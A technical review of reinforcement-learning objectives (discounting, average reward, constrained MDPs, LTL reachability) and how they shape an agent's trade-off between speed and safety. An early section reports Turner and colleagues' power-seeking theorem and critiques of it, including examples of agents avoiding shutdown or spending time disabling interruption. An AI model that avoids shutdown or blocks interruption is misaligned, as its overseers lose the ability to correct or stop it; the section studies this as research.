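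Yu and Heidt's implementation takes the direct route because one of its subroutines looks for the policy with the shortest expected time to the exit. The objective does not depend on speed here, but the subroutine had to select some route. To address this, they propose another algorithm that aims for near-optimal bias, which it approximates with discounted values.

### Patience and power

An agent that maximises gain in a task with lasting rewards can delay for any finite time without reducing its gain. It can wait for an inspection, but it can just as well spend the time acquiring resources or disabling its off switch. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a theorem about which of these behaviours to expect when nothing is known about the agent's goal.

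Turner and colleagues fix an environment and vary the reward function. For each policy, they record how the agent divides its time between states in the long run. It might stay in one state forever, for example, or alternate between two. Each reward function makes some of these long-run behaviours average-optimal. They take any reward function, reassign its values to the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting functions favour each set of behaviours.

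Suppose that swapping some pairs of states turns the smaller of two sets into part of the larger, and that neither set shares states with the remaining behaviours worth considering. Then at least as many of the reassigned reward functions favour the larger set as favour the smaller, because whenever a reward function favours the smaller set, exchanging the rewards of the paired states gives a reward function that favours the larger.

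Shutdown is usually a terminal state, so it allows only one long-run behaviour. If the agent could otherwise end up in several different states, most reward functions make it average-optimal to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, death leads to a single "game over" screen, while survival keeps thousands of possibilities open, so average-optimal players tend to stay alive even under rewards unrelated to the game's score.

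Discounting can make an agent much more likely to accept immediate shutdown when the alternatives are distant. Suppose an agent can be shut down at once or continue for another 100 steps and then settle in any of nine other states. Each of the ten final states gives a fixed reward per step, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and no other state gives any reward. An average-optimal agent accepts shutdown only if the shutdown state has the highest reward, which has probability 0.1. With discounting, the probability of accepting shutdown rises to about 0.19 at γ = 0.999 and about 0.67 at γ = 0.99, where the delay reduces the value of the alternatives by nearly two-thirds.

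Turner and colleagues measure a state's power as the best value the agent can achieve from it, averaged over reward functions and excluding the reward for already being there. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a terminal state has a power of 1/2, and a state where the agent can either stay or move to one other terminal state has a power of 2/3. At γ = 1, power depends only on which long-run behaviours are available, not on how long the agent takes to reach them. Since power changes continuously with γ, an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so at discount factors close enough to 1. It is only a conjecture that optimal agents with such discount factors would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

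The proof assumes a finite, fully observable MDP with the required symmetry and an agent that behaves optimally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks are often only partly observable, that trained policies are rarely optimal, and that designers do not pick rewards at random. The action that leads to the most power is also not always the one most often optimal. In their counterexample, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour.

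*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later extended the result to other decision rules that a designer can redirect from one goal to another. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that such results describe tendencies across many possible goals and establish nothing about a particular agent. Turner has also argued that trained policies do not optimise reward.

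In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the theorem shows at most that agents tend to avoid shutdown, and that claiming they would disempower humanity is a further step. Thorstad also argues that "power" here means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent whose goal is to save whales would seek it too.

In his second objection, he imagines Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland replaces the shutdown state and is big enough, the same theorem implies that the agent goes there under most reward functions. If twenty such states replaced shutdown in the ten-state example, at equal distance from the start, an average-optimal agent would end up in one of them with probability 20/29, or about 0.69. One could reply that a sensible agent would value all twenty alike, which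 brings the probability back to 0.1. But anyone who replies this way accepts that counting states is not a reliable guide to what agents want.

Thorstad's third objection is that an agent maximises its own rewards, even if most rearrangements of them would favour something else. An agent that values shutdown most will shut itself down. The objection seems right, and it limits the theorem to cases where the goal is unknown or went wrong in a way that resembles a random reassignment of rewards.

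Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a weaker claim. He replaces discounted rewards and MDPs with decision trees and arbitrary preferences over final outcomes, and concludes that power is useful for most goals. But he argues that this is of little help in predicting what an agent will do, because we often can't tell which of two options gives more power without knowing the agent's goal. It is more helpful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of obtaining near-absolute power.

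If we know the agent's goal, we don't need to count reward functions. Suppose that before taking the slow route, the agent can spend 1,000 steps making sure that nobody can interrupt it, which raises its chance of success from 0.99 to 0.991. If it receives a single reward for reaching the goal and γ = 0.999, the preparation lowers the value from 0.942 to 0.347, so the agent skips it. If it instead receives the reward at every step after reaching the goal and maximises gain, the preparation is worth doing, even if it takes a million steps.

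Restarts do not reliably prevent this. If the agent had to repeat the preparation before every attempt, the gain would fall from 0.0198 to about 0.0009. But if it prepares once and the effect lasts, the gain on the slow route rises to 0.01982, because a single preparation of any finite length does not affect the long-run average. So the same agent would rush each delivery at a 10% risk of failure, yet spend as long as necessary on gaining a lasting advantage.

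## Constraints on risk and time: how much freedom they leave

A constrained MDP, which optimises one quantity while keeping others within limits, lets a designer treat speed and safety separately instead of combining them into one number. The agent can either minimise time or keep it within a limit, and this choice largely determines how much the agent hurries.

### A linear program over expected visits

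A planner that knows the model can solve a constrained MDP by first deciding how often the agent should take each action, and then working out the policy. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s during one attempt. Together, these numbers form the policy's occupation measure. In every state where the attempt can continue, expected departures must equal expected arrivals, with one extra arrival for the start:

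Σₐ x(s, a) = [1 if s is the start, otherwise 0] + Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′),

where the last sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. Every expected total is then a weighted sum of these numbers. The expected time is the sum of all of them, and the chance of success is the expected number of arrivals at the goal, since an attempt can arrive only once. The objective and the limits are all linear, so this is a linear program. In state s, the policy takes action a with probability x(s, a) divided by the total for that state.

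Trevizan, Thiébaux and colleagues (2016), in *Heuristic Search in Dual Space for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, plan with expected visits because a planner can solve the resulting program in polynomial time, whereas writing the same limits in terms of state values makes the problem non-convex.

The method does not need a discount. Dufour and Piunovskiy (2013), in *The expected total cost criterion for Markov decision processes under constraints*, prove under technical conditions that the program's optimal value is the true constrained optimum for total costs, and that the agent needs only randomised policies that depend on the current state. For long-run averages, *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) gives a similar program in which x(s, a) is the fraction of time the agent spends in state s taking action a.

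The three-route example has only one decision, so the planner only has to choose the probability of each route.

### Minimising time under a limit on risk

Suppose the designer wants the shortest average time with a success probability of at least 0.95. With each route's name standing for its probability, the program is

minimise 10·fast + 50·slow + 500·very slow,

subject to fast + slow + very slow = 1 and 0.90·fast + 0.99·slow + 0.99·very slow ≥ 0.95.

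The very slow route takes longer than the slow one without being safer, so the agent never uses it. Taking the fast route instead of the slow one saves 40 steps but lowers the chance of success by 0.09. The slow route succeeds with probability 0.99 and the limit is 0.95, so the agent can give up 0.04 of that probability. It therefore takes the fast route with probability 0.04/0.09 = 4/9 and the slow one with probability 5/9, averaging about 32 steps.

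| Required success | Probability of fast | Probability of slow | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.92 | 7/9 | 2/9 | 18.9 |
| 0.95 | 4/9 | 5/9 | 32.2 |
| 0.98 | 1/9 | 8/9 | 45.6 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| Above 0.99 | No policy qualifies | | |

The agent uses all the permitted risk to go faster. Under the 0.95 limit, it fails in 5% of attempts, although it could fail in only 1% by always taking the slow route. A designer using this constraint should therefore choose a limit whose full risk they would accept, rather than expect the agent to stay well below it.

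The agent can even use the permitted risk to avoid trying at all. If there were no fast route and the agent could decline to set off, it would decline about 4% of the time, lowering the average from 50 steps to 48.

### Maximising success under a deadline

Now the designer swaps the roles, so that the agent maximises its chance of success and may take at most d steps on average. If d is 10, it has to take the fast route. Between 10 and 50 it mixes the fast and slow routes, and its chance of success is

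0.90 + 0.00225(d − 10).

Each extra permitted step raises the chance of success by 0.09/40 = 0.00225. At d = 30 the agent takes each route with probability 0.5 and succeeds with probability 0.945. At d = 50 it always takes the slow route, and more time cannot improve its chance of success.

When the limit d exceeds 50 steps, the earlier ties between faster and slower routes return. With d = 100, the agent succeeds with probability 0.99 whether it always takes the slow route or takes the very slow one in up to a ninth of its attempts. If d is 500 or more, it can take the very slow route every time.

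The deadline also limits how often the agent takes the million-step route, which an agent that only maximises success would always take. With d = 100, the agent could take that route only once in about 20,000 attempts. It would still use its spare time this way, because doing so raises its chance of success by about 0.000000005. With that route available, extra time slightly raises the chance of success until the deadline reaches a million steps.

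### The multiplier as a price of time

The value of an extra step is the Lagrange multiplier of the deadline, and it acts as an implicit step cost. Let P(π) be the chance of success under policy π and T(π) its expected number of steps. The Lagrangian charges a price λ ≥ 0 for every step over the deadline and gives the same amount back for every step under it:

L(π, λ) = P(π) − λ(T(π) − d) = P(π) − λT(π) + λd.

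The last term is the same for every policy, so for a fixed λ the agent faces an ordinary undiscounted problem with a reward of 1 at the goal and a penalty of λ per step.

The correct λ minimizes the highest achievable L. With d = 30 and λ below 0.00225, the slow route is best and overruns the deadline by 20 steps, so raising λ lowers L. Above 0.00225, the fast route is best and leaves 20 steps unused, so raising λ increases L. The minimum is at λ = 0.00225, where L equals 0.945, the best chance of success that the deadline allows. The two routes tie at this λ, so the agent can mix them.

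With d = 60, the slow route already fits within the deadline at a price of 0. Any higher price would raise L, so the correct price is 0. In general, an optimal policy and price satisfy

λ(T(π) − d) = 0.

So either the agent uses exactly the permitted time, or time has no price. In the three-route example, the pressure to hurry disappears once the deadline exceeds the 50 steps that the agent needs for its best chance of success. (At exactly 50 steps, any price from 0 to 0.00225 satisfies the conditions.)

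The same calculation applies when the agent minimises time under a limit on risk, but the multiplier is then a penalty for failure. It is 40/0.09 ≈ 444 steps, the dead-end penalty at which the fast and slow routes tie. A designer who sets a risk limit instead of a penalty does not need to know the right penalty, because the algorithm finds it.

Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, shows that under certain conditions the best Lagrange multiplier (the weight on the constraint) recovers the constrained optimum for total costs, even with a countably infinite number of states. But the multiplier alone does not specify how to mix the policies that tie for best. An algorithm that adjusts the multiplier and always follows the single best policy would keep switching between the fast and slow routes.

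*Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (Schmalz and Trevizan, 2025) deals with this using a two-stage algorithm, CARL. CARL first searches for the best penalty weights on the limits by solving a series of ordinary shortest-path problems. It then finds all the policies that tie for best under those weights and mixes them so that the mixture meets every limit with a positive weight exactly. Schmalz and Trevizan prove that an optimal policy never requires mixing in any other policies. CARL solved 1,264 of 1,290 benchmark problems, compared with 808 for the best earlier methods.

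### Accepting any policy within the limits

A designer can also set limits on both risk and time without optimising either. Suppose the agent must succeed with probability at least 0.95 and take at most 100 steps on average. It may always take the slow route. It may also take the fast route up to 4/9 of the time, or the very slow route up to about 15% of the time if it offsets some of the extra steps by sometimes taking the fast route. If the time limit were 500 steps, it could take the very slow route every time.

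Within the limits, the agent has no incentive to save time, but it also has none to reduce its risk below 5%. As with the undiscounted goal reward, details such as initial values and action order may determine what it does. For example, a learning algorithm that stops changing the policy once it meets the limits may settle on the fastest acceptable mixture because training began with the fast route.

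A designer who wants an agent to act slowly can require the steps that take time. Suppose the very slow route includes ten inspections and the others include none. If every attempt must include at least ten inspections, the agent always takes the very slow route, even if it is trying to minimise time. If attempts must only average five inspections, it takes that route in just half of its attempts. If it must also succeed with probability 0.95, it takes the very slow route with probability 1/2, the fast route with probability 4/9 and the slow route with probability 1/18. Two constraints can therefore lead to a mixture of three routes. In general, an optimal policy for a finite problem with k constraints needs to mix at most k + 1 deterministic policies.

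### What averages hide

The 4/9 mixture has a 95% chance of success only before the agent chooses its route. Afterwards, the chance is 90% on the fast route or 99% on the slow one. In 1,000 attempts, the agent would take the fast route about 444 times and fail about 44 of them, and it would fail about 6 of its 556 attempts on the slow route. If failures on the fast route harm people nearby, those people are exposed to most of the failures despite the 95% average.

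If the agent can't randomise, it takes the slow route every time, because that is the quickest single route that meets the 0.95 limit. It then fails in only 1% of attempts. Trevizan and colleagues mention other reasons to prefer deterministic policies, such as that people find them easier to understand and trust. But finding the best deterministic policy under constraints is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every problem.

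A limit on average damage can also permit rare disasters. Suppose a robot is allowed to cause an average of one unit of damage per attempt. A policy that scratches the robot every time, causing one unit of damage, meets this limit, but so does a policy that causes 1,000 units of damage in one attempt out of 1,000 and none in the rest.

If the limit applies to a long-run average, early violations don't affect whether the agent meets it. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) defines such a limit by replacing rewards with costs in the formula for the gain. An agent that causes an accident at each of its first 1,000 steps and never again has a long-run average of 0 accidents per step, so it meets any limit on that average.

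The same work also defines a limit on discounted cost, which has the opposite problem because late violations hardly count. If each failure costs 1 and γ = 0.99, a route that is certain to fail at step 500 has an expected discounted cost of only 0.007. It would meet a limit of 0.05, while the fast route, with a discounted cost of 0.09, would not. Removing the discount from the reward therefore isn't enough if the designer leaves it in the safety limit.

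### A failure limit when the agent restarts

A limit on failures per step can stop an average-reward agent from hurrying, even when it restarts immediately after each attempt. The fast route has 0.01 failures per step, the slow route 0.0002, and the very slow route 0.00002. The table assumes the agent can also wait between attempts.

| Limit on failures per step | Best use of time | Successes per step |
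|---|---|---|
| None | Fast route always | 0.09 |
| 0.005 | Fast route for 49% of the time, slow for 51% | 0.054 |
| 0.0002 | Slow route always | 0.0198 |
| 0.00002 | Very slow route always, or slow for a tenth of the time and waiting for the rest | 0.00198 |

Under the strictest limit, the agent uses up its permitted failures before it runs out of time. The slow and very slow routes both give 99 successes per failure, so finishing an attempt sooner only gives the agent more time to wait. The marginal value of time therefore falls to zero, even though every success allows another attempt.

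*ACPO* (2023) introduces Average-Constrained Policy Optimization, a learning algorithm for such problems. It adapts trust-region methods, which keep each policy update small, and uses bounds on how an update changes the long-run averages. According to the chapter on it in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), ACPO outperformed other leading algorithms adapted to average-reward constraints in simulated control tasks. This is evidence that agents can learn under these limits, but not that they give up speed for safety in a task with a goal.

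### Limits on probabilities and on individual states

A chance constraint limits the probability of exceeding a threshold instead of limiting the average. Suppose at most 5% of attempts may take more than 40 steps. The agent then has to take the fast route at least 95% of the time, and its best chance of success is about 0.905. If only the average number of steps had to stay within 40, it could achieve 0.968.

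A chance constraint limits how often the agent is late, but not how late it is. In the permitted 5% of attempts, it could take the very slow route instead of the slow one. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages the worst outcomes, so it also accounts for the length of the delay. If the slowest tenth of attempts may average at most 40 steps, the agent can take the slow route 7.5% of the time or the very slow route about 0.6% of the time.

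When a failure ends the attempt, a chance constraint is the same as a constraint on the average number of failures, because that average equals the probability of failing. A required success probability of 0.95 is therefore a chance constraint, and the agent can still meet it by mixing routes.

A stricter designer could require every attempt to stay within a limit. Trevizan and colleagues point out that this is usually impossible if the agent can revisit a state, because it might do so any number of times. If the agent retries after failure, for example, the fast route takes 11.1 steps on average, but no finite number of steps is guaranteed to be enough.

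Another option is to apply the limit from every state the agent reaches, including the start. Once the agent has set out on the fast route, its chance of success is 0.90, so a limit of 0.95 at every step before the outcome would rule that route out, and the agent would always take the slow one. If the limit also covered the dead end, no route would qualify.

*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker version. Its limit applies only to states from which some policy can meet it, and from any other state the agent should maximise its chance of success. No policy can succeed with probability above 0.90 from a state on the fast route, so those states are exempt. The limit does apply at the start, but the 4/9 mixture is allowed because its success probability there is exactly 0.95.

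Requiring the highest achievable chance of success gives the lexicographic rule. Trevizan and colleagues note that their planner could apply this rule by solving two constrained problems, using the best chance of success from the first as a limit in the second. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) developed learning algorithms for any ordered list of rewards and proved that they converge to lexicographically optimal policies. They also compared these algorithms with constrained methods for imposing safety limits.

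### Planning experiments

Trevizan and colleagues tested their planner, i-dual, on three kinds of problem with different roles for time.

- In search and rescue, a vehicle must find a survivor and reach safety as quickly as possible with a limit on expected fuel. Driving faster uses more fuel, so the limit can slow the vehicle down.
- In a 20-storey building, the planner minimises the elevators' movements. Time appears only in the limits, which cap each passenger's expected waiting and travel times.
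- In a block-stacking task, the planner minimises the cost of its actions while the expected number of exploding blocks stays below a limit. The limit was the lowest feasible one to two decimal places, which left almost no spare risk.

I-dual builds the linear program gradually and uses estimates of the remaining costs to ignore unpromising states. In a block-stacking problem with a limit of 0.10 explosions, it took 9.7 seconds on average, while solving the full linear program took 849 seconds. With a single elevator, however, solving the full program was faster than the versions of i-dual that guarantee an optimal policy. These experiments show that planners can handle such limits in sizeable problems, but they did not measure how quickly the resulting policies reached their goals, since the reported times are for finding a policy.

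### Learning to arrive at minimum cost

In a minimum-cost reach-avoid problem, the agent must reach a goal without entering an unsafe region, at the lowest total cost. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) treats arrival and safety as hard requirements and leaves the arrival time free. Its method, RC-PPO, assumes that actions have no random effects.

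RC-PPO expands the state to include whether the agent has ever been unsafe and how much of its cost budget is left. An attempt succeeds only if the agent reaches the goal safely within its budget. The algorithm trains one policy for a range of budgets, then searches for the smallest budget that allows success.

So and colleagues tested RC-PPO on six simulated control tasks. It reached the goal about as often as the best alternatives, at up to 57% lower cost. Two of the tasks show how the cost determines the speed:

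- In Pendulum, a weak motor must swing a pendulum upright. Small forces cost nothing, so time has no price of its own. The agent learned to build up energy over several swings, and took longer to arrive but used less energy.
- In WindField, a drone flies through a city in the wind, and its cost includes a constant power draw. The agent learned to move with the wind at first, and arrived sooner at a lower cost.

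The constant power draw acts as a step cost, so the second result is what shortest-path theory predicts. The first result is direct evidence that a trained agent will take longer when time isn't penalized and moving faster uses more energy. But Pendulum has no unsafe region, so the agent took longer to save energy rather than to avoid danger.

Most of the alternatives that So and colleagues tested either subtracted a weighted cost from the goal reward or maximised the goal reward under a limit on cost. When the weight on cost was high, agents often failed to reach the goal. RC-PPO also outperformed every combination of weights tried in an extensive search. These results are good evidence against choosing weights by hand, but weaker evidence against constrained MDPs in general, because the constrained alternatives discounted both reward and cost and limited the cost rather than requiring the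 agent to reach the goal.

RC-PPO reintroduces a discount for training because its Bellman equation is otherwise hard to learn from. The discount does no harm, as So and colleagues prove, if γ is high enough for the length of the task. In the simplest case, where the largest possible miss and the smallest margin of success are equal in size, γ^T must exceed 1/2 for a task of T steps. At γ = 0.99, which they used in their experiments, this condition holds for tasks of up to 68 steps.

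### When actions have random effects

Pan and colleagues extend the problem to random outcomes by requiring a minimum success probability p, and they encountered a similar difficulty with discounting. One standard way to certify a policy uses its discounted goal value, which can never exceed its true chance of success. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.7, a designer could therefore certify the fast route, whose discounted value is 0.814, but not the much safer slow route, whose discounted value is 0.599.

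Pan and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the average of γ^T over successful attempts. In the three-route example, this recovers the true probabilities of 0.90 and 0.99. A learner has to estimate the correction from its own successes, so the result no longer guarantees that the policy meets the limit. In their experiments, the correction made the estimates more accurate and led to policies with lower costs.

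The main tests with random effects used two simulated robots, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged runner, with 10% random noise in the actions. With p set to 0.5, the hopper reached its goal safely about 94% of the time and the runner about 80%. Exact optimisation would have used any remaining allowed risk that could lower the cost. The learning algorithm tends to succeed more often than required because it removes the part of each cost-reducing update that conflicts with success.

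Varying p for the hopper gave three patterns:

- At p = 0, it hardly moved. Its costs were minimal and it rarely reached the goal, like the robot that stays in its dock when only wear counts.
- Between 0.1 and 0.7, it usually reached the goal at a moderate extra cost.
- From 0.8 to 1, its costs rose sharply, while its success rate barely improved.

Pan and colleagues compared methods that limit the average cost in these tasks with one that limits CVaR and with Sauté, which aims to keep every run within a budget. The latter two methods are stricter, and they were so cautious that in some cases they hardly ever reached the goal. Pan and colleagues attribute this to costs that arise at every step, and note that the same methods work well when only a few unsafe states have a cost. A strict limit on a cost that grows with time can therefore discourage an agent from completing the task.

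### Has anyone measured slow, safe arrival?

None of these experiments directly tests whether an agent with enough time uses it to arrive more safely. Such a test would vary the deadline and record both arrival times and failures. Pan and colleagues also found longer trajectories in Pendulum, but the benefit was again lower energy use.

The closest result comes from *Risk-Aware Motion Planning and Control under Unknown Dynamics with Hybrid Observations*, which uses a penalty instead of a limit. A simulated drone had to cross an area with blind regions, where it could not measure its position and might drift off course. When the penalty weight for drifting was 1, it flew through a blind region and arrived after about 361 seconds. With a weight of 300, it went around to avoid that risk and took about 411 seconds, 14% longer. The experiment compared one journey at each weight and did not measure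 how often either route would fail.

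## Learning to maximise the chance of arrival

Suppose an agent must learn by trial and error to maximise its chance of reaching the goal, however long that takes. The easiest plan would be to keep an ordinary discounted learning algorithm and choose rewards that make it learn the right policy. Researchers have mostly studied this plan for tasks written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements such as "eventually reach the goal" or "always stay off the stairs". The agent then maximises the probability that the statement comes true.

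"Eventually reach the goal" is the reachability objective, and the other LTL tasks reduce to it. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) describes the reduction in two steps. The first step finds the situations from which the best policy is certain to succeed, which depends only on which transitions are possible. The second maximises the chance of reaching one of them.

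### A discount factor chosen in advance

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a designer who knows the states and actions but not the transition probabilities, and who must choose the rewards and discount factor in advance. They prove that for some sets of states and actions, every choice of rewards and discount factor gives the wrong policy under some transition probabilities.

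Their counterexample has four states, which we can call the start, the goal, the dead end and the waiting room. From the start, the agent can either try to go straight to the goal, at some risk of landing in the dead end, or enter the waiting room, where it has a fixed chance of moving to the goal at each step.

Suppose first that the direct attempt always works and the agent can never leave the waiting room. The rewards must then favour the direct attempt by some margin. Because of discounting, whatever happens after some step t can add no more than half that margin. Now suppose the probabilities change slightly, so that the agent eventually leaves the waiting room, but almost never before step t, and the direct attempt very occasionally fails. The discounted values hardly change, so the direct attempt still has the higher one, even though only the waiting room now leads to the goal with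 certainty.

The failure can be large. With a goal reward of 1, γ = 0.99 and a release chance of one in 10,000 per step, the waiting room has a discounted value of about 0.01, so the agent would prefer a direct attempt that succeeds only 2% of the time. The proof works for any bounded reward, including one that depends on the agent's whole history, so choosing a different bounded reward does not fix the failure.

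A Blackwell optimal policy still exists for any given probabilities, but the designer would need to know those probabilities to find a high enough γ. For example, at γ = 0.9999 the agent prefers the slow route to the fast one, but it would switch if the slow route took more than about 963 steps.

Average reward does not have this problem. Alur and colleagues show that a reward of 1 at every step after arrival gives each policy a gain equal to its chance of success, whatever the transition probabilities. However, a learning agent can only estimate these probabilities, and a tiny error can turn the best policy into the worst. Their example is an agent that must stay in a safe state forever. An action that always keeps it there is perfect, but if that action has even a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the state at each step, the agent is certain to leave eventually.

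### Why no number of trials is enough

The standard guarantee for a learning algorithm is that it is probably approximately correct (PAC). For example, a PAC algorithm might find a policy within 0.05 of the best one, with 95% confidence, after a number of samples that depends only on these two figures and the size of the model. Such algorithms exist for discounted rewards. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that they exist for an LTL task only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the agent has succeeded. "Reach the goal within 500 steps" meets this condition, unlike "eventually reach the goal".

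They explain the difficulty with two models that look almost identical. In both, the agent has two actions, and either one usually leaves it where it is. With a small probability p, one action leads to the goal and the other to a dead end, but the models differ in which action leads to the goal. Repeating one action is therefore certain to succeed or certain to fail, depending on the model, and the agent can only guess which action is right until it has seen one of the rare transitions.

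If a transition has probability p, the chance of seeing it in N trials is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at one in a million and 10,000 trials, that is about 1%. More trials would raise this chance, but no number is enough for every model, because p could be even smaller. If the agent knew that every possible transition had a probability of at least one in a thousand, about 3,000 trials would show with 95% confidence whether this one was possible.

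Discounting makes this problem learnable by making the choice of action matter very little. At γ = 0.99 and p = one in a million, the right action has a value of only about 0.0001, so an agent that guesses wrong still has a nearly optimal policy. A deadline of 500 steps has a similar effect, because the right action then succeeds with probability 0.0005. The guarantee and the pressure to hurry both arise because success in the distant future has almost no value.

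A deadline long enough for all three routes keeps the task learnable without favouring the slow route over the very slow one, but to set it the designer has to know roughly how long a good route takes.

In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) build the discount into the logic. "Eventually reach the goal" has a value of λⁿ if the agent arrives at step n, where λ is below 1, and "always stay safe" has a value of 1 − λⁿ if the first failure comes at step n. They give a PAC algorithm for this logic, but an agent following an optimal policy tries to reach the goal as soon as possible.

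Other researchers kept ordinary LTL and translated it into rewards with adjustable parameters. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) reviews several of these schemes and concludes that they match the original task only at a limit the parameters can never reach.

### Discounting visits instead of steps

Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, keep a discount factor but stop it from penalising delay. An automaton tracks the agent's progress on the task, much like a checklist. Some of its states are accepting, and the agent completes the task if the automaton visits accepting states infinitely often. For "eventually reach the goal", the automaton enters an accepting state on arrival and stays there.

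Under eventual discounting, each visit to an accepting state gives a reward of 1, multiplied by γ for every earlier visit. Steps between visits don't reduce the reward. A successful run therefore always earns

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

whether the visits are one step apart or a thousand.

Voloshin and colleagues show why this matters with a choice between two actions. Action A always leads to a loop that visits an accepting state every second step. Action B has probability α of leading to an accepting state that the agent revisits at every step, and otherwise leads to a dead end.

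| Objective | Value of A | Value of B | B is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discounting | 1/(1 − γ²) | α/(1 − γ) | α > 1/(1 + γ) |
| Average reward | 1/2 | α | α > 1/2 |
| Eventual discounting | 1/(1 − γ) | α/(1 − γ) | Never, for α < 1 |

Voloshin and colleagues give the threshold for ordinary discounting as 1/2, which is its limit as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.5025. With α = 0.6, both a discounted agent and an agent that maximises average reward would accept a 40% chance of permanent failure, even though another option is certain to succeed.

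A higher discount factor makes this worse. With α = 0.6, the discounted agent takes the safe action if γ is below 2/3 and the risky one if γ is above it. In the three-route example, the agent takes a risk to arrive sooner, and raising γ removes that incentive. Here it takes the risk to collect rewards more often, like the delivery robot that restarts after every attempt, and it gains more from this when γ is higher.

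Eventual discounting has an error of its own, because an agent may visit accepting states several times and then fail. A robot that should patrol two rooms forever, for instance, might complete ten rounds before falling down the stairs, and it keeps the reward for those rounds. If the values are multiplied by 1 − γ, a successful run scores exactly 1, while a failed run with n visits scores 1 − γⁿ, which is at most n log(1/γ). From this, Voloshin and colleagues derive the bound

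best chance of success − chance under the chosen policy ≤ 2 log(1/γ) · O,

where O is the expected number of accepting visits in failed runs, under the policy for which this number is highest. If O is 10, the loss is at most about 0.20 at γ = 0.99 and 0.02 at γ = 0.999. If some policy can complete thousands of rounds before failing, these discount factors give no useful guarantee.

When the agent has to reach a goal only once, a failed run has no accepting visits, so O and the bound are both 0. The three routes are then worth 90, 99 and 99 at γ = 0.99. Eventual discounting therefore gives the same ranking as an undiscounted goal reward, including the tie between the slow and very slow routes. It also leaves the learning problem of Yang and colleagues unsolved, because the agent can still wait any length of time for the rare transition without losing value. Voloshin and colleagues' experiments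 mainly tested a separate technique for reusing experience, so they are not evidence about how cautious the resulting agents are.

### DeepLTL and the case for efficiency

In *DeepLTL*, Jackermeier and Abate (2024) train a single neural network policy to carry out LTL instructions it did not see in training. They decided against eventual discounting because it ignores efficiency, arguing that in practice people often prefer an agent that finishes in fewer steps even if it succeeds slightly less often. They therefore discount every step, although their appendix contains a version of the example above in which this leads the agent to prefer a 0.99 chance of success to certain success.

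Their training also penalises safety violations. An attempt earns 1 for completing the instructions, −1 for breaking a safety condition and 0 otherwise. If each dead end on the three routes counts as a violation, the penalty lowers the discount factor at which the fast and slow routes tie from about 0.9976 to 0.9949. This makes the agent more cautious, but it still takes the fast route at γ = 0.99.

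In tests on 16 complex tasks in three simulated environments, DeepLTL had the highest or joint-highest success rate on every task, ranging from 86% to 100%. It also took the fewest steps on all but three tasks, excluding a competitor that never succeeded. On one robot navigation task, it succeeded 96% of the time in about 260 steps on average, while the two competing methods succeeded 89% and 67% of the time and took more than 400 steps.

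DeepLTL was both faster and more successful here because it plans better than its competitors. Measuring how much discounting lowers the success rate would instead require training the same system with and without it. Jackermeier and Abate explain how to combine their method with eventual discounting but leave the experiment to future work.

### Guessing the probability of the rarest event

Knowing the smallest transition probability makes PAC learning possible, so Palasamudram and colleagues' algorithm guesses it and keeps lowering the guess. At stage k, the algorithm assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2^k. It aims for a policy within 1/2^k of the best, with a 1/2^k chance of error. It then runs simulations, builds a model from them, collapses the end components, and computes lower and upper bounds on each state's chance of success. Finally, it picks the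 best policy according to the model.

The proof that this works has three parts.

1. At some stage the guess falls below the true smallest probability. From then on, the PAC guarantee holds at every stage.
2. A finite model has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a gap between the best chance of success and the next best. Once the tolerance is smaller than this gap, a nearly optimal policy has to be optimal.
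3. The permitted chances of error add up to a finite number. By a standard result, the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the algorithm then makes only finitely many errors, with probability 1.

After some finite stage, the algorithm therefore produces only optimal policies. For the three routes, the smallest probability is 0.01 and the gap is 0.09, so the guarantee of optimality starts at stage 7. If we add the million-step route with its 0.9901 chance of success, the gap shrinks to 0.0001 and the guarantee starts at stage 14. The algorithm isn't given the smallest probability or the gap, so it can't determine when it has reached that stage. The result therefore doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues, who rule out a sample size calculated in advance but not eventual success.

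The proof requires far too many simulations to be usable. The number depends on a lower bound on the chance of seeing the rarest transition in one simulation. For ten states, two actions, a smallest probability of 0.01 and random exploration on a tenth of the steps, that bound is about 10⁻³³. Palasamudram and colleagues call the required number astronomically large and use a much smaller one in their experiments, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover those runs.

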